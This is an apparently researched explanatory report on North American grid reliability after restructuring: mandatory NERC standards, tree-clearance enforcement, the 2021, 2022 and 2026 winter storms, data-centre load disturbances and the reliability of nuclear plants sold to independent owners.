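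But some of this neglect began before restructuring. The task force quoted the analyst Eric Hirst, who wrote in 2000 that transmission capacity had been falling relative to demand for two decades, or since about 1980. Along the third FirstEnergy line to fail, investigators found the stump of a 14-year-old tree in the middle of the strip that the company was supposed to keep clear. The tree had started growing around 1989, so the company or its predecessors must have left it standing through at least one full clearing cycle.

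Counts of large blackouts do not show the rise in later years that would be expected if restructuring had made them much more common. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large blackouts in North America*, examined NERC's records from 1984 to 2006 and found that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) reports from the same research that about 12 blackouts a year affected more than 50,000 people, a rate that stayed fairly constant. These counts could still miss a small effect, or a rise in restructured states that improvements elsewhere cancelled out.

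Another widely quoted figure seems to contradict this. International Business Times' *Aging US Power Grid Blacks Out More Than Any Other Developed Nation* cites federal data showing that the grid lost power 285 percent more often than in 1984. Both findings could be right if the increase came mostly from smaller outages, or from utilities reporting more of them. Counting only blackouts above a fixed size is the better guide here because that count is less sensitive to changes in reporting. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Most Comprehensive Analysis of Electricity Reliability Trends* (2015) likewise found that outages had not become more frequent in recent years, but that customers spent more time without power, mainly because of severe weather.

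The size of the 2003 blackout is also weak evidence of decline. Hines and colleagues found that blackout sizes follow a power law, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. The grid will therefore occasionally have an enormous blackout even if its condition has not changed.

The critics' claim about spending remains untested. Researchers could compare spending on tree clearing, staff and equipment in restructured states and elsewhere, but they would also have to estimate how much any cuts had raised the risk of a cascade. IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* (2013) reported that the tools for measuring this risk were still immature.

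## What changed when reliability standards became mandatory?

NERC's reliability standards were voluntary until June 2007, when they became enforceable under federal law. A company that lets a tree grow too close to a major American power line now breaks the law even if the line never fails. Several measures of the grid's performance have improved since the first years of mandatory standards, but nobody has established how much of the improvement the standards caused.

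### Why voluntary rules lasted so long

The utilities that founded NERC in 1968 wanted to prevent another blackout like the one in 1965 and to avoid federal control. In 1967 the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, had asked Congress for authority over the grid's reliability, and the industry offered to police itself instead. Regional groups of utilities wrote operating guides and relied on one another to follow them.

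This worked tolerably well because utilities gave up little by following the rules. Neighbouring utilities did not compete for customers, so an operator lost nothing by telling the next company that a line was out of service. State regulators generally let utilities add the cost of tree crews and spare lines to their rates. The same engineers dealt with one another for years, and a company that ignored the rules could expect less goodwill when it needed emergency power.

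A utility's financial incentive to prevent blackouts depended heavily on whether it could recover the cost, as an invented example shows. Suppose a utility could spend an extra $2 million a year on clearing trees to cut the yearly chance of a $6 billion regional blackout from 2 percent to 1 percent. The region would save an average of $60 million a year. If only 2 percent of the damage fell on the utility's own customers, they would save $1.2 million, less than the work costs. A monopoly that could pass the $2 million on to its customers would have no financial reason to refuse, while a company with frozen rates would have to take the money out of its profits.

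Many restructured states froze retail rates, and competition weakened tree clearing mostly indirectly, through these freezes. A utility in a state that never restructured could also save money by skimping on tree clearing until its regulator next reset its rates.

Competition more directly discouraged companies from cooperating. Traders could profit from learning that a rival's power plant had broken down, so companies had a reason to keep breakdowns secret. A seller told to cancel a power sale to protect an overloaded line now lost money, and a competitor might make the sale instead.

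After the blackouts of 1996, western utilities signed contracts agreeing to pay fines for breaking certain rules, but the contracts bound only the companies that signed. By the end of the 1990s, NERC's leaders were asking Congress for enforceable standards. Their proposal became law only after the 2003 blackout.

### Who can order what

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required FERC to choose one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the bulk power system. FERC chose NERC in July 2006. In March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, but ordered improvements to 56 of those it approved. The approved standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, according to NERC's *State of Reliability 2013* (2013). Canadian provinces made their own arrangements, and Ontario and New Brunswick gave the standards legal force.

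The Act divided the work between NERC, which has the technical expertise, and FERC, which has the government's authority.

| FERC can | FERC cannot |
|---|---|
| Approve a standard or send it back to NERC | Write the standard itself |
| Order NERC to deal with a particular problem by a deadline | Use the standards to make anyone build power plants or lines |
| Review NERC's penalties and impose its own | Apply the standards to local distribution wires |

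The Act also required NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates. Its trustees therefore come from outside those companies, although the companies' employees still do most of the drafting of standards and much of the voting on them.

### Writing the tree standard

NERC wrote its first standard for trees near power lines after the 2003 blackout. It covered lines of at least 200 kilovolts and required each owner to have a programme for managing vegetation, but let owners choose their own clearances. FERC approved this version in 2007 and ordered NERC to set minimum clearances and cover important lines at lower voltages.

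The revision had to go through these steps:

1. A drafting team, mostly engineers from the industry, wrote a text and published it for comment.
2. The team answered the comments, revised the text and put it to a vote.
3. NERC's trustees adopted it and sent it to FERC.
4. FERC published a proposal to approve it, took further comments and issued a final rule.

Any person or organisation with a material interest in the grid could register to vote in one of ten groups. The groups were transmission owners, system operators, utilities that served retail customers, utilities that depended on others' lines, generators, electricity marketers, large customers, small customers, governments and NERC's regional bodies. For a standard to pass, at least three-quarters of those who had signed up for the ballot had to vote, and it needed a two-thirds majority calculated by group. If 60 of 100 transmission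 owners and all 12 small customers voted yes, the first group counted as 0.6 and the second as 1. Groups with fewer than ten voters carried less weight.

The process was slow, taking six years from FERC's order for changes to its final approval. NERC sent the revised standard to FERC on 21 December 2011, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). FERC proposed approving it ten months later, in *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2012), and gave final approval on 21 March 2013. The final rule, FERC's *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013), extended the standard to certain lines below 200 kilovolts.

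NERC's *FAC-003-4 Transmission Vegetation Management*, a later version, combines three types of requirement so that a company has several chances to prevent an outage. One type concerns results and requires owners to keep plants outside a minimum distance from the wire, roughly four feet for a 345-kilovolt line like those that failed near Cleveland in 2003. Wires sag in the heat and sway in the wind, so crews must clear much more space than that.

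Owners must also inspect their lines every year, finish the clearing they planned for the year, and warn the control room promptly if a tree is about to cause a fault. NERC first calculated the minimum distances between lines and vegetation from formulas for how far electricity can jump through air. FERC asked for tests on real vegetation, which showed that some of the distances were too short, and NERC lengthened them.

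### Audits and fines

NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional bodies. One of them, ReliabilityFirst, covers Ohio and neighbouring states and, according to its *Impact Report 2025*, monitors and enforces the standards under authority from NERC and FERC. Auditors normally visit the companies that operate transmission lines at least every three years. For the tree standard, they can compare inspection records and work plans with what crews cleared. Companies also report their own violations, which usually reduces the penalty.

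If a regional body finds a violation, the company can settle or contest it. NERC reviews the result and files any penalty with FERC, which has 30 days to intervene. NERC also checks the regional bodies' work. In 2011 NERC proposed deleting a requirement that it verify earlier audits, but FERC made NERC keep the requirement temporarily, according to the Energy Bar Association's *System Reliability & Planning Committee* (2013).

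The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised that limit above $1.5 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller. The largest was $25 million, which Florida Power & Light agreed to in 2009 over a 2008 blackout. NERC's own largest penalty was $10 million, in 2019, for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the company's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy.

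According to ReliabilityFirst's lawyer Max Reisinger, NERC and the regional bodies settled eight cases between January 2020 and August 2025 against companies that had let vegetation come too close to a line. In *Enforcement Explained*, Reisinger (2025) puts the average penalty for breaking the tree standard at more than $200,000 per violation, the highest for any standard outside cybersecurity. About 58 percent of the violations in these settlements posed a serious risk to the grid.

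Some owners had inspected their lines when the trees had no leaves. Others had miscalculated how far wires would sag, or left a new line off the clearing schedule. Many had hired contractors for the work and not supervised them properly.

An average fine of $200,000 is a tenth of the extra yearly spending in the invented example, so it would not persuade a purely profit-seeking company to clear its trees. The possibility of a much larger fine and the cost of the repairs and new procedures that settlements require may do more. A clear legal duty also makes it easier for a utility's engineers to justify the spending to their managers and state regulators.

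### How competitors can write rules together

Companies that meet to write technical rules could also agree on prices or adopt a rule that keeps out a rival. Some earlier reliability bills in Congress would have explicitly protected this work from antitrust law, but the 2005 Act contains no such exemption. The Supreme Court had already held, in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), that federal regulation of electricity did not in itself exempt a utility from antitrust law.

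Another Supreme Court case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), concerned a private association whose electrical code many governments adopted as law. The association considered a proposal to allow plastic conduit, a type of tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The Court held that a maker of plastic conduit could sue the steel conduit makers under antitrust law, even though governments relied on the code.

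NERC weights votes by group, which makes its ballots harder to pack. Drafting meetings are generally open, and NERC's guidelines forbid participants to discuss prices, costs or how to divide up customers. FERC checks each standard before it takes effect. The 2005 Act requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but forbids it to defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition.

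A company that follows an approved standard is obeying a federal rule, not a private agreement with its rivals. That approval would not protect companies that used the meetings to fix prices.

### Did the grid become more reliable?

No consistent national record covers the years both before and after June 2007. Reports of grid disturbances to the Department of Energy rose sharply when NERC's reporting rules became mandatory that year, probably because more companies reported. The best available comparison is between the first years of enforcement and recent years, using NERC's 2013 report and its *2025 State of Reliability*, which covers 2024.

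| Measure | Early years | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission failures that cut off customers, excluding weather | 9 a year in 2008–2011, 2 in 2012 | 6 |
| Protection equipment misoperations | 1,904 in the year to September 2012 | 1,085 |
| Time high-voltage circuits were out, excluding planned work | 0.36–0.47% in 2010–2012 | 0.28% |
| Time large transformers were out, excluding planned work | 0.53–1.08% in 2010–2012 | 0.28% |

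The circuit and transformer figures suggest real improvement, although the early ones cover only three years. The failures that cut off customers are too few to show a steady trend. NERC's *State of Reliability* for 2014 reported a significant decrease in these failures, but the 2024 figure is three times that of 2012. They are also small, with the median failure in 2024 cutting off 86 megawatts, compared with the 61,800 megawatts of demand affected in 2003.

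A misoperation happens when protection equipment, such as a relay, fails to act or acts when it should not. The number of misoperations in the table fell by 43 percent, but NERC narrowed the definition in 2016, so a failed relay no longer counted if the rest of the protection worked correctly. The more recent figures are easier to compare. Misoperations fell from 6.4 percent of all protection operations in 2020 to 5.6 percent in 2024. In the western grid, the rate was 4.3 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC, its regional body.

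Misoperations still occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission-related grid events of 2024. They occurred in 42 of the 116 significant events that NERC (2013) recorded in 2012, but the two shares are not directly comparable because the 2012 total also includes other kinds of event. Human mistakes, mostly wrong settings, caused 43 percent of misoperations in 2024.

NERC's data imply that trees still cause about 400 failures a year on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. These failures are less severe than those from any other cause NERC tracks, and the worst of them did far less damage than the worst failures from other causes. This fits the idea that the standard has kept trees from setting off large cascades. The standard does not stop trees outside the strip that owners must clear from falling onto lines, which Reisinger says happened about 28 times a year between 2020 and 2025.

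Operators still sometimes lose the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. In 2024 there were 27 complete losses, none of which led to the loss of a power plant, a transmission line or any customer's supply. NERC's data don't show whether this was because operators had better backup plans or because the weather was milder and demand lower.

The worst failure under the enforceable standards came on 8 September 2011, four years after they took effect. A disturbance that began in Arizona cascaded into a blackout affecting about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Operators again had too little information about what was happening in neighbouring systems.

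### Other explanations

Some of the apparent changes reflect how companies count incidents. Companies in the eastern grid recorded 38 events in 2019, and one in 2024, in which power flows exceeded a critical safety limit for more than ten minutes. The 2019 figure was high partly because one company had found that its operators sometimes missed these events and had installed a system to record them automatically. That company then worked to reduce the number of events, which accounts for much of the later improvement.

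Utilities also replaced old relays, built new transmission lines and installed better monitoring equipment. Demand for electricity in the United States grew little between 2007 and 2020, which gave the grid more room for error. Any of these could have improved reliability without the standards, though the standards probably prompted some of the investment.

The absence of another blackout like the one in 2003 is weak evidence that the mandatory standards worked. The Northeast had two region-wide cascades in the 38 years from 1965 to 2003. At that rate, the chance of having none between June 2007 and December 2026 would be about 36 percent even if the standards had no effect.

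NERC produces most of the evidence on its own performance, and FERC's regular reviews of NERC start from NERC's self-assessment. No independent study appears to have measured how the standards affected outages. The blackout counts by Hines and colleagues, for instance, stop in 2006. A useful study could compare outages caused by trees growing into lines just above and just below 200 kilovolts, since the vegetation standard covers all of the first group but few of the second. If the standard works, these outages should have fallen faster on the higher-voltage lines.

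### Slow, industry-run and bureaucratic?

Critics say the industry has too much control over its own rules. A large utility can vote in several groups, because it may own transmission lines and power plants, serve retail customers and trade electricity. If the voters produce a weak standard, FERC cannot write its own.

In March 2010, FERC objected that an industry ballot could block a standard it had ordered. NERC then gave its trustees the power to override the normal process in such cases. The trustees first used that power in August 2024, after industry voters had rejected a standard requiring solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected during brief disturbances.

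Defenders of industry voting argue that the people who run the grid know which rules will work. The tree standard offers some support for both sides. Six years was a long time to wait for minimum clearances, but the first distances still proved too short, so a quicker process might have produced a worse rule. NERC can act faster by issuing alerts that recommend changes. Companies must report how they responded, but they do not have to follow the recommendations.

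Good evidence supports the complaint about paperwork. NERC confirmed 5,115 violations between June 2007 and the end of 2012, and judged that 85.3 percent posed minimal risk. Only 81, or 1.6 percent, were serious. Violations of cybersecurity standards made up 44 percent of the total. These figures could mean that companies complied with the most important rules, or that auditors spent much of their time on trivial matters. FERC and NERC accepted part of the criticism. In 2012 they began handling minor violations without penalties, and in 2013 FERC approved the removal of 34 requirements that did little for reliability.

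For ordinary customers, a larger limitation is that the standards exclude local distribution, where most interruptions begin. Congress left those wires to the states, which already regulated them, and a failure on a neighbourhood line rarely spreads to another state. The exclusion makes sense for preventing cascading failures, but even perfect compliance with NERC's standards would not prevent most power cuts.

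### Data centres and a shortage of power

The standards apply to organisations that NERC has registered, such as grid operators and owners of lines and power plants. They have so far not covered large data centres, although these can now disturb the grid as much as a major power plant can. When a fault makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, a data centre may switch to its own backup supply to protect its computers. If many do so together, supply on the grid suddenly exceeds demand. Voltage and frequency rise, and power plants may shut down to avoid damage.

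On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia using 3.8 gigawatts disconnected in this way, the largest such event in PJM's history. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM responded by considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. Data centres had already cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts twice in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's latest State of Reliability report.

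NERC's first response shows the limits of its authority. It prepared its highest level of alert, asking for better modelling, monitoring and protection where large computing facilities connect to the grid. NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) list the recipients as transmission owners, planners and grid operators, not data centres. NERC now proposes to register some data centres as "Computational Load Entities" and write mandatory standards for them. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both organisations sent proposals on computing loads to FERC in November 2026.

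Data centres pose a problem similar to the one that voluntary rules could not solve before 2007. The owner benefits from disconnecting early, while everyone else on the grid bears the risk. Standards can address this if NERC writes them quickly enough. They cannot do much about a shortage of power plants, because the 2005 Act does not let FERC or NERC order anyone to build one.

That shortage is becoming more serious. NERC found risks to resource adequacy over the next decade in 13 of the 23 areas it assessed in 2025, and its forecast of growth in summer demand was 69 percent higher than the previous year's. Conventional plants are also losing more of their capacity to breakdowns, with a forced outage rate of 9.2 percent in 2025 compared with the usual 7 to 8 percent. Most large coal units are more than 40 years old (Utility Dive, 2026).

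NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, told Congress in March 2026 that many measures of how the grid operates were strong, but that demand was growing faster than supply (Robb 2026).

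## Did monopoly utilities do better than markets in recent winter storms?

Neither monopoly utilities nor markets did consistently better. In February 2021 the competitive Texas market had far larger blackouts than the neighbouring regions, where integrated utilities owned most of the power plants. In December 2022 several integrated utilities in the Southeast cut off customers, while PJM, the country's largest electricity market, did not. Plants froze under both systems. A region's ability to import power and its spare winter capacity explain the size of its blackouts better than who owned the plants.

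### Texas in February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. Most of the plants on that grid compete to sell power, although some cities and cooperatives kept their own. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry, describes an arctic front that brought temperatures of 6°F (−14°C) to Austin. Soon after midnight on 15 February, plants were failing faster than ERCOT could replace their output.

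When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the grid's current falls. It fell so far that operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of plants, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They cut off enough customers in time, but plants kept failing, and ERCOT had to keep cutting power for nearly three days. At the worst point it cut 20,000 megawatts, about 27 percent of the highest demand it had ever served.

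More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The state's final official count was 246 deaths, many of them from hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning. Estimates based on deaths above the normal number for those weeks are as high as 800.

An average of 34,000 megawatts of ERCOT's capacity was unavailable for more than two days. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions the inquiry covered, frozen equipment caused 44 percent of plant failures, and fuel problems caused 31 percent. Mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell, caused another 21 percent. In 81 percent of the freezing failures, the plant froze even though the temperature was above the minimum its owner had stated for it.

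The fuel problem was mostly a shortage of natural gas. Gas wells also produce water, which froze and blocked them. As a result, output in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half of January's average. Many power plants had contracts that let pipelines interrupt their deliveries, so they lost supply when gas ran short. Some of the power cuts also hit gas facilities that were supplying power plants, which worsened the shortage.

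### The same storm in neighbouring regions

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid in all or part of 14 states, from North Dakota to northern Texas. MISO South includes Louisiana, Mississippi and Arkansas. In both regions, integrated utilities own most of the plants and recover their costs through regulated rates. All three regions had wholesale markets, so the comparison is mainly about who owned the plants and how the owners were paid.

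| | Texas (ERCOT) | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, megawatts | 123,057 | 94,232 | 41,865 |
| Average capacity unavailable on the worst days, megawatts | 34,000 | 20,000 | 14,500 |
| Most load shed for lack of power, megawatts | 20,000 | 2,718 | 700 |
| Length of those cuts | over 70 hours | over 4 hours | over 2 hours |
| Generating units with no winter plan | 7% | 15% | 4% |

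Texas had far worse blackouts without having far worse plant failures. Unavailable capacity equalled 28 percent of the installed total in Texas, 21 percent in SPP and 35 percent in MISO South. These shares understate the failures in Texas and SPP, which have many wind turbines that operators never expect to run at full output. Leaving wind and solar out of the installed totals raises the shares to 40 percent in Texas and 30 percent in SPP, and barely changes MISO South's. On either measure, the integrated utilities of MISO South lost roughly as much of their fleet as the competing companies in Texas.

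MISO and SPP could import power because the weather was milder further east. Transfers into MISO from its eastern neighbours peaked at nearly 13,000 megawatts, and some of that power went on to SPP. The transfers overloaded lines, and MISO cut off about 2,000 megawatts of demand to protect them, but neither region had a blackout on the scale of the one in Texas. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 megawatts. Texas utilities had kept their grid separate since long before restructuring, largely to avoid federal regulation, so competition did not create this weakness.

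El Paso Electric, an integrated utility in far west Texas outside ERCOT, provides better evidence for monopoly. After cutting off customers during a freeze in 2011, it spent money protecting its plants, and it had very few outages in 2021. But the cold was less severe there, and El Paso could draw on the western grid.

### Did the Texas market pay too little for winter protection?

ERCOT's market pays generators mainly for the energy they deliver. PJM and some other operators also hold capacity auctions, which pay owners to promise that their plants will run when needed. Critics of the Texas design argue that owners there had made no such promise and had no steady income to pay for insulation and heaters they might need once a decade.

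Defenders of the design reply that high prices during shortages do the same job. In 2021 Texas let the wholesale price rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to protect a 500-megawatt plant, and a severe freeze comes once in 20 years. If the plant runs for 70 hours during the freeze and earns $8,000 per megawatt-hour above its fuel cost, it makes $280 million. That averages $14 million a year, far more than the protection costs.

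But that reward depends on other plants failing. If every owner protects its plants, there is no shortage, and the profit might be only $50 per megawatt-hour. The same 70 hours would then bring in $1.75 million, or $87,500 a year, far less than the protection costs. Companies pursuing their own profits will therefore leave some plants unprotected.

The price cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour did not reflect the harm that blackouts do. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the outages cost the Texas economy between $80 billion and $130 billion. Even if ERCOT had cut 20,000 megawatts for the full 70 hours, the lower estimate would come to about $57,000 per megawatt-hour, more than six times the cap. The market therefore probably gave owners too little reason to prepare for a long freeze.

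Paying for capacity might not have solved the problem. Texas had about 85,000 megawatts of plants other than wind and solar, well above its record winter demand of 69,871 megawatts, but too few plants worked in the cold. Payments would have helped only if they came with strict tests or penalties.

Others blame the gas supply and weak rules. Gas problems caused 27 percent of plant failures, and even a well-insulated plant needs fuel. But freezing at the plants caused considerably more failures, so gas cannot be the main explanation. The argument about rules is stronger. No federal cold-weather standard applied to plant owners in any of the three regions, and the share of units without a winter plan was twice as high in SPP, which has regulated utilities, as in Texas. The official inquiry does not settle how much the market's design mattered, because FERC and NERC left that question out of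 its scope.

### The Southeast in December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott hit two-thirds of the country just before Christmas 2022. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that 90,500 megawatts of generating capacity were unexpectedly out of service at once, more than in any earlier winter storm. Temperatures were mostly 15 to 30°F below normal, compared with 40 to 50°F below normal in the coldest areas in 2021, but they fell quickly. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) recorded a 46°F drop in five hours.

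TVA is a federal corporation that owns power plants and lines across seven states and sells most of its power through 153 local companies. It lost more than 6,000 megawatts of generation between midnight and the morning of 23 December, and cut 5 percent of its load that morning. The next morning it cut 10 percent, more than 3,000 megawatts. According to FERC (2023), the cuts lasted nearly eight hours in total. ScottMadden, a consultancy, reports that neither TVA nor Duke Energy had ordered rolling blackouts before.

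Duke, the integrated utility that serves much of the Carolinas, cut off about 500,000 customers on 24 December. South Carolina's Office of Regulatory Staff found that Duke had badly underestimated demand and that cracked insulation and frozen instruments had stopped some of its plants. The software that should have rotated the outages then failed, so staff had to restore power by hand. Duke told customers to expect outages of 30 to 60 minutes, but they lasted three to ten hours. Duke disputed several findings. It said that forecasting models rely on similar past days, and that there had been no similar day in December.

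Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities, which operate together, also cut power to some customers, as did two utilities in South Carolina. In total, operators cut more than 5,400 megawatts, the most they had ever deliberately cut in the eastern grid. The Kentucky companies had a legal duty to meet their customers' demand, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) opened an investigation into why they failed to.

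PJM's plants also performed badly. PJM lost nearly 46,000 megawatts, about a quarter of its capacity, even though its auctions paid plant owners to be available and its rules penalised them for failing. It first sent emergency power to its neighbours, then cut those deliveries as its own plants failed. The Kentucky companies ran short partly because they lost 400 megawatts from PJM.

PJM officials said they came "close" to shedding load. They asked grid operators in the Northeast for emergency reserves five times, and could still have cut demand by about 1,700 megawatts by lowering voltage slightly across the system. PJM also relied on the shared grid. At 4:25 a.m. on 24 December, supply in the worst-hit area was 2,754 megawatts short of what operators had scheduled, and PJM accounted for 2,162 megawatts of the shortfall.

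PJM's success may owe more to its size and the time of year than to competition. Its demand usually peaks in summer, so much of its capacity is spare in winter. TVA's demand peaks in both seasons, and it set a winter record during the storm. Southern Company, another integrated monopoly, avoided load shedding with emergency power from Florida Power and Light, also an integrated utility. PJM includes integrated utilities in Virginia and West Virginia, so the storm was not a clean comparison of monopolies and markets.

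Two storms are too few to show which system is more reliable. Each hit one group of regions hardest, and different paths might have reversed the results. But the storms do disprove the claims that integrated utilities reliably protect their plants against cold and that capacity payments ensure plants will run.

### From advice to rules

Texas had winter power failures before it opened its electricity market to competition. Houston was colder in December 1989 than in 2021, and the integrated utilities of the time also had to cut off customers, though far fewer than in 2021. State regulators recommended better winter protection, but many of the plants that failed in 1989 failed again in February 2011. In that freeze, operators in Texas and the Southwest cut off more than 5,400 megawatts of customer demand.

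FERC and NERC published 26 recommendations for the electricity industry that August. They advised plant owners to insulate exposed pipes, maintain the cables that heat pipes, build wind breaks, train staff and find out how cold their plants could safely get. NERC's standards had been enforceable since 2007, but none required winter protection, so owners could ignore the advice. Ten years later, 78 generating units in the three regions hit by the 2021 storm still had no winter plan, and many of the existing plans failed.

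After a near miss in the South in January 2018, FERC and NERC staff recommended considering a mandatory cold-weather standard. FERC approved the first federal standard in August 2021, six months after the Texas disaster, but it did not take effect until April 2023, after Winter Storm Elliott.

Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* traces the stricter standard that followed, EOP-012, through three versions. The current version took effect in October 2025 and covers 1,314 plant owners. Each must calculate an extreme cold temperature for its site, below which only 0.2 percent of winter hours since 2000 have fallen. Plants entering service from October 2027 must be able to run at that temperature from their first day. Owners of existing plants have 24 months to repair faulty cold-weather protection and 48 months to add new equipment.

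The 2021 inquiry also recommended giving owners a chance to recover the cost of these improvements. Independent owners have a harder time doing this because they have no regulated rates, but the rule requires them to provide the same protection as utilities.

Texas moved faster with its own mandatory rule. ERCOT staff had completed 4,079 inspections of power plants and transmission equipment by October 2025. But federal electricity standards do not cover gas wells, and protecting wells from freezing is still voluntary in most of North America.

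### The winter of 2025 to 2026

Operators did not shed load during the latest winter. The table compares the worst moments of recent winter storms, although they covered areas of very different sizes.

| Storm | Unplanned plant outages at worst, megawatts | Load shed at worst, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 14,702 | 5,412 |
| January 2014 | 9,800 | 300 |
| January 2018 | 15,600 | 0 |
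| February 2021 | 65,622 | 23,418 |
| December 2022 | 90,500 | over 5,400 |
| January 2025 | 71,022 | 0 |
| January–February 2026 | similar to January 2025 | 0 |

Winter Storm Fern brought snow, ice and prolonged cold to the eastern two-thirds of the country in late January 2026. About a million people lost power, mostly because ice brought trees down on local lines. In testimony to Congress, Robb called the storm a "near-miss" for the larger grid. Operators declared 26 energy emergencies, including two at the highest level, and reserves ran low in the Carolinas.

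Texas did much better in Winter Storm Fern than in the 2021 storm. ERCOT's *Post-Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) records no emergency alert, no appeal to save electricity and no systemwide outages. ERCOT (2026) estimated that large users helped by cutting their demand by about 9,000 megawatts at the Monday morning peak, including 4,100 from cryptocurrency miners, who can shut down when power becomes expensive. Plant outages in three earlier Texas storms, in 2024 and 2025, were about 8,000 to 10,000 megawatts, compared with more than 30,000 in 2021, though those storms were less severe.

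PJM's outages also fell, averaging 18,000 to 19,000 megawatts, well under half of its 2022 losses. Regions with mostly utility-owned plants did not consistently do better or worse than PJM. Goggin (2026), a consultant, reported that 25 percent of gas capacity was out of service at peak demand in SPP, where integrated utilities dominate, compared with 12 percent in PJM and 7 percent in MISO, where most plants also belong to integrated utilities.

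FERC credited the improvement partly to the new standards, though it and NERC were again judging their own rules. It also credited earlier preparation and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made more plants available. Howland (2026) reports in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that power transfers between regions also helped avoid blackouts.

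It also helped that Fern was milder than forecasters first expected and that closed schools and businesses reduced demand. The 2026 outages were much smaller than those of 2022 but about the same size as those of January 2025. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) found that forced outages in the winter of 2024 to 2025 were consistent with past performance, so the benefit of the first standards was not yet visible in that measure.

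Many owners have not reached their deadlines for adding protection, so the rules' full effect may take years to appear. In November 2026 NERC reported that most generators had prepared for extreme cold, but Robb warned that the grid "continues to face serious reliability risks during the winter period" (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*).

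## Are restructured electricity systems less reliable on average?

Restructuring did not make power plants less reliable, and in the United States it probably made nuclear reactors more reliable. Its effect on how often customers lose power is harder to measure, because most interruptions start on local wires that stayed under monopoly. The most worrying finding is that spare generating capacity may have shrunk where markets opened. With demand from data centres growing, this has become an argument for letting utilities own power plants again.

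### Plants sold and plants kept

Utilities in restructured states sold their plants in different years, and most utilities elsewhere sold none, so researchers can separate the effect of a sale from changes that affected every plant. The invented figures below show the share of the year that each of three plants was able to run.

| | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant sold in 1999 | 80% | 88% | 91% |
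| Plant sold in 2002 | 80% | 83% | 91% |
| Plant never sold | 80% | 83% | 86% |

The plant sold in 1999 improved by 8 points by 2001, while the unsold plant improved by 3, so the estimated effect of the sale is 5 points. The plant sold in 2002 gained the same 5 points three years later. A national change, such as a new safety rule, could not explain both gains, because it would have reached all three plants at once. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

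The method overstates the gain from selling plants if owners sold the ones that were about to improve anyway. Benson (2019, *Unbundling the Atom*) checked this for American nuclear reactors and found that reliability before 1996 did not predict which reactors utilities later sold. Liberal state politics and long construction times were better predictors. The method can also understate the gain if unsold plants copied the sold ones' practices.

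Fabrizio and colleagues estimated from this kind of comparison that restructuring cut labour and other non-fuel costs. They studied large fossil-fuel plants that utilities still owned, because plants usually dropped out of the public data once independent companies bought them. Their results therefore show how utilities behaved as competition approached, not how the new owners behaved. They also had to adjust for breakdowns, which raise repair bills and reduce output. Without that adjustment, some of the estimated savings would have nearly doubled.

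Lower costs could mean that managers cut waste or neglected maintenance. Records of how much the plants ran help distinguish the two.

### Did sold reactors run more?

Independent power producers took over almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors, starting in the late 1990s. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the accompanying mergers were associated with a 10 percent improvement in reactors' operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. They valued the extra electricity at $2.5 billion a year. According to Benson, higher operating costs and new equipment offset about 14 percent of that, so the new owners do not seem to have made the gain by underfunding the reactors.

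Most reactors must shut down while workers replace spent fuel. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, an owner selling power in a competitive market loses $720,000 for each day of downtime. A regulated utility has less to lose, because its rates generally cover its approved costs. Average refuelling outages in the United States fell from 80 days in 1997 to 33 in 2017. Utilities that kept their reactors also shortened their outages, so the sale of reactors to competing owners explains only part of this improvement.

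Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, replicated the finding that selling reactors raised their output. The result held with more years of data and after accounting for environmental rules that took effect at about the same time.

Competition may not explain all of the improvement. Restructuring also moved many reactors from local utilities to a few specialised operators, and by 2012 the three largest companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. A company with a dozen reactors can send experienced crews from one to the next and learn from each outage. Because the sales and the mergers happened together, it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

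### Evidence from other countries

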